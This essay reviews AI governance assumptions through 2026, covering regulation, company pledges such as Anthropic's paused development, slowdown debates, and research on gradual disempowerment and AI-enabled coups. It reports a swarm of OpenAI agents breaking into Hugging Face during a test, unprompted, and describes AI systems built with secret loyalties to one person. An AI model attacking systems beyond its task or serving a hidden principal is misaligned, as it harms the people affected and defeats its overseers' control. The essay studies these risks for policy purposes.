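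Then several governments retreated from regulating AI. California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models (the most capable ones) in 2024, though he signed a lighter one a year later. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He signed an order on advanced AI security in June 2026, but according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it kept government review of new models voluntary and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, just before most of them were due to apply.

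Voters brought the subject back in the November 2026 elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

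By early December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, and Republicans still held the White House. Most of the strictest bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

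So the assumption was wrong about attention and only partly wrong about binding rules, at least in the United States. Bostrom, a philosopher, had erred in the other direction. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a sudden leap in ability. He expected more intervention than the United States had attempted by the end of 2026, which counts against the idea that philosophers forget about the state.

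Dafoe also gave much of the evidence against his own remark. In a paragraph on public opinion, he recalled that voters had turned governments against nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, and that the Soviet satellite Sputnik had changed American technology policy within months, although President Eisenhower's officials had tried to play it down. He cited the right precedents and asked the right question, whether regulating AI might become a campaign issue ("as already seems to be happening in Europe"), but he ranked both low.

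Political scientists and economists had older ideas that fit the zigzag. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would cost, and loses interest, though the issue can regain attention later. AI policy from 2023 to 2026 looks a lot like this. But it is easy to find a theory that fits afterwards, and Downs gave no dates. In his paragraph, Dafoe suggested studying people who had lost jobs or lived under new forms of surveillance, but he did not mention data centres or electricity bills, which turned out to anger people most.

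### Whether companies could bind themselves

Many people close to the field hoped that AI companies could restrain themselves. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first. The company's founders were mostly computer scientists and entrepreneurs.

Amodei, a biologist by training, set out a fuller theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says he helped found Anthropic in the belief that responsible practices would "encourage other companies to match us", which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

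OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the company so that it could put the mission before profit, tested the idea of self-restraint on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees and Microsoft could take the company's value elsewhere.

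In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that promise (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Armstrong and colleagues had predicted nearly this rule. In their model, when every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. A smaller lead therefore makes the leader less cautious. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. A mathematician and a philosopher thus described in 2013 why a pledge like Anthropic's would be hard to keep.

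In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the measures were largely voluntary, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and Trump encouraged "self-policing". Nobody can enforce the accord in court. But by December a White House task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, so the accord may still have some effect through political pressure.

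On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, though smaller research runs would continue. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees into work such as safety, monitoring and compliance.

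The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since only the company knew the original date and decides when to resume. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This illustrates how institutions, in this case securities law, can make a voluntary promise more believable.

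The economist Mancur Olson gave a general account of such failures in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group will usually not contribute to something that benefits all of them unless someone compels them or rewards them individually. Amodei's theory includes an individual reward, since he expects a company with good practices to attract better staff, but talented recruits may be worth much less to a company than being first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

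By late 2026 Amodei no longer thought voluntary action was enough, and he asked Congress to impose rules on every leading developer. In 2018 Dafoe had listed the view that profit, power and overconfidence would "strongly work against safety" alongside more hopeful views, without choosing between them. An economist trained in Olson's work might have warned the field more firmly, but people in the field already knew the argument.

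### Whether anyone could slow AI down

The third assumption was that nobody could slow AI development. Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability encouraged this view. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

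In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because the extra time would have been useless. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A person could oppose the 2023 pause simply because it seemed too early, though critics of the field's politics sometimes treat every opponent as a technological determinist.

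In 2026 many of the same people changed their minds about slowing down. Employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter on *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the software company Hugging Face during a test. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his call. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents with its agents.

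Amodei still distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

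The lead over China is central to this dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work by training on the outputs of American models, copying proven techniques and reading published research. If American laboratories held back each new model for six more months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are estimates, since nobody has tried either policy, but they weaken the argument that any country that slows down will lose.

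Trump was the main obstacle. He had said in September that the country would not put the brakes on AI, and NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* quotes his slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins". Investors took the election result more seriously, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day during the sell-off that followed. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three December bills, had a Republican sponsor and would let federal officials limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. A bill that directly regulated the pace of AI would have seemed far-fetched in 2023.

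Companies delayed some work by weeks or months, mostly after frightening incidents, and no government forced them to. This refutes the claim that slowing was out of the question, but not the claim that a long pause is infeasible. Several people had argued for taking a slowdown seriously. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. A year earlier, Cremer and Kemp had complained that the field was too quick to dismiss stopping AI, and they used historical cases to show that politics can hold a technology back. Kemp has a doctorate in international relations, so the critics can fairly cite this as evidence for their view. But Max Tegmark, who led the organisation behind the 2023 letter, is a physicist, and the idea that competition makes slowing impossible is common in neorealist international relations.

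### Newer work on institutions and economics

Since 2024, several researchers have written about how AI could do great damage through institutions and markets without a sudden machine takeover. Four of these works have drawn the most attention.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how people could lose control to AI gradually. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters, just as some oil-rich states get by without taxing or consulting their citizens. Losing power in one area also makes it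 harder to protect in others, since people with no economic power find it harder to influence politics.

In Kulveit and his colleagues' account, people can lose power without any machine rebelling. Each company that replaces a worker and each ministry that automates a decision may be acting sensibly. One objection is that people would notice and vote to stop it, as American voters began to do in 2026. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that those voters still had jobs and paid taxes, so the election is weak evidence about a world in which they don't. Another objection is that the owners of AI companies would keep their power, which may be true but would leave everyone else no better off.

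The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also has a doctorate in mathematics, distinguished two kinds of AI existential risk in a paper she first released in 2024. A *decisive* risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption, until society can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived. In her scenario, that shock is a cyberattack that causes blackouts.

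Suppose that a large blackout has a 1% chance of leading to collapse in a healthy society, a 3% chance if people have stopped trusting official information, a 3% chance if the banks are fragile, and a 30% chance if both are true. A researcher who studied each weakness separately would add two percentage points for each to the original 1%, arrive at 5%, and miss the 25 points that come from the combination. This is the same mistake, applied to AI, that Cremer and Kemp attributed to people who assess hazards one at a time.

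In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has needed help. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to obey. An AI system that replaced them might not. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which this could help a small group:

- *Singular loyalty*: the systems openly obey one person, such as a head of state or chief executive.
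- *Secret loyalty*: someone builds systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve that person, even after others have deployed them in the army or government.
- *Exclusive access*: one group has much better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside experts search them for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest models. A government that wanted a coup could ignore such rules, so the protections have to be in place before it tries. Dafoe had raised the central point of their report in a single sentence in 2018, when he warned that autonomous weapons might let a dictator repress people without officers' consent.

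Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with much of this literature about how fast AI will change society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, people's first use of those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. They usually compare AI to the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with a motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules, habits and organisations to slow AI in the same way. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to many possible harms, and are wary of drastic measures meant to stop a superintelligence.

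The Hugging Face attack is a problem for their argument because agents did things nobody had asked for, well before most companies had reorganised around AI. The argument is also weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. But AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy changes slowly, so their forecast for hospitals, courts and factories may still hold.

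None of the four works has a political scientist or economist as its lead author. Kulveit trained as a physicist, and two of his co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, are computer scientists. Davidson studied physics and philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who draw heavily on economic historians. This counts against the idea that people need training in social science to notice institutions. Such training may still be useful, since all four works rely on ideas that social scientists developed, such as the effect of oil revenue on democracy. Political scientists in the subfield may also have influenced them. Dafoe, for example, thanked Hadshar in 2018.

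### The case for the technical focus

Defenders of the field can fairly reply that its founders took advanced AI seriously when most social scientists did not. In 2018, four years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, Dafoe still described scholarly attention to what he called the AI revolution as "negligible". If political scientists had run the Oxford institute from 2005, they might have produced better work on war and democracy but hardly any on AI, and there might have been no governance programme for a political scientist to lead.

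Understanding the technology also showed people which political questions to ask. One can't think about limiting computing power without knowing that the best models need enormous amounts of it, or about model theft without knowing that a thief can copy a trained model. A specialist in legislatures who assumed in 2018 that AI would remain a set of narrow tools would have had little reason to study how Congress might regulate superintelligence.

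This reply explains why the field needed technical people, but not why it needed so few others. Dafoe accepted the field's arguments about AI and brought a political scientist's questions with him, so the institute could have hired someone like him earlier if it had wanted to and Oxford's faculties had allowed the appointment. The reply is also weaker now because, after the summit, the new laws and the 2026 election, nobody has to persuade political scientists that AI is worth their attention.

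In the field's early years, governance researchers were already following what governments did. In a podcast about the agenda, for example, the Future of Life Institute and Dafoe discussed a French national AI strategy and an American defence law, both then new. Researchers found it harder to tell which parts of politics would matter most.

### Hiring, questions and review

To avoid repeating these mistakes, an institute should hire for the subjects it lacks, not for "social science" in general. Dafoe's agenda was strongest on relations between states, and he underrated domestic politics. Someone who studies elections, legislatures or local opposition to power stations would have added more than a second scholar of great-power rivalry. OpenAI's board might have learned more from an expert on corporate control than from either kind of scholar. It would also help to employ people who, like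 Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that AI will change everything quickly, because they ask questions that a group expecting rapid change may skip.

Choosing questions well costs less than hiring. Research groups make many political assumptions without writing them down. They could list these each year, give each a date and a probability, and ask a few outsiders what is missing. "Congress will pass a law by the end of 2027 that lets a federal agency block the release of an AI model" is easier to score than "Governments will act too late." If one researcher gives the first a 5% chance and a colleague gives it 50%, writing it down would show them that they disagree.

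Reviewers could also treat the politics of a proposal as part of its design. For any plan to make AI safer, they might ask:

- Who has to act, and what would they lose by doing so?
- Who can check that they have acted?
- What stops them from giving up when a rival pulls ahead?
- What happens after the next election?

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The company bears the burden of waiting and can end the experiment at any time. The rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. An outside evaluator with access to the company might be able to check some of this, but could not make it continue. Amodei has proposed that Congress require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. That addresses the problem of a rival pulling ahead, but it depends on politicians who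 may lose office.

The review also needs people who understand the technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The agents ran on an unreleased model and the attack began during a test, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.
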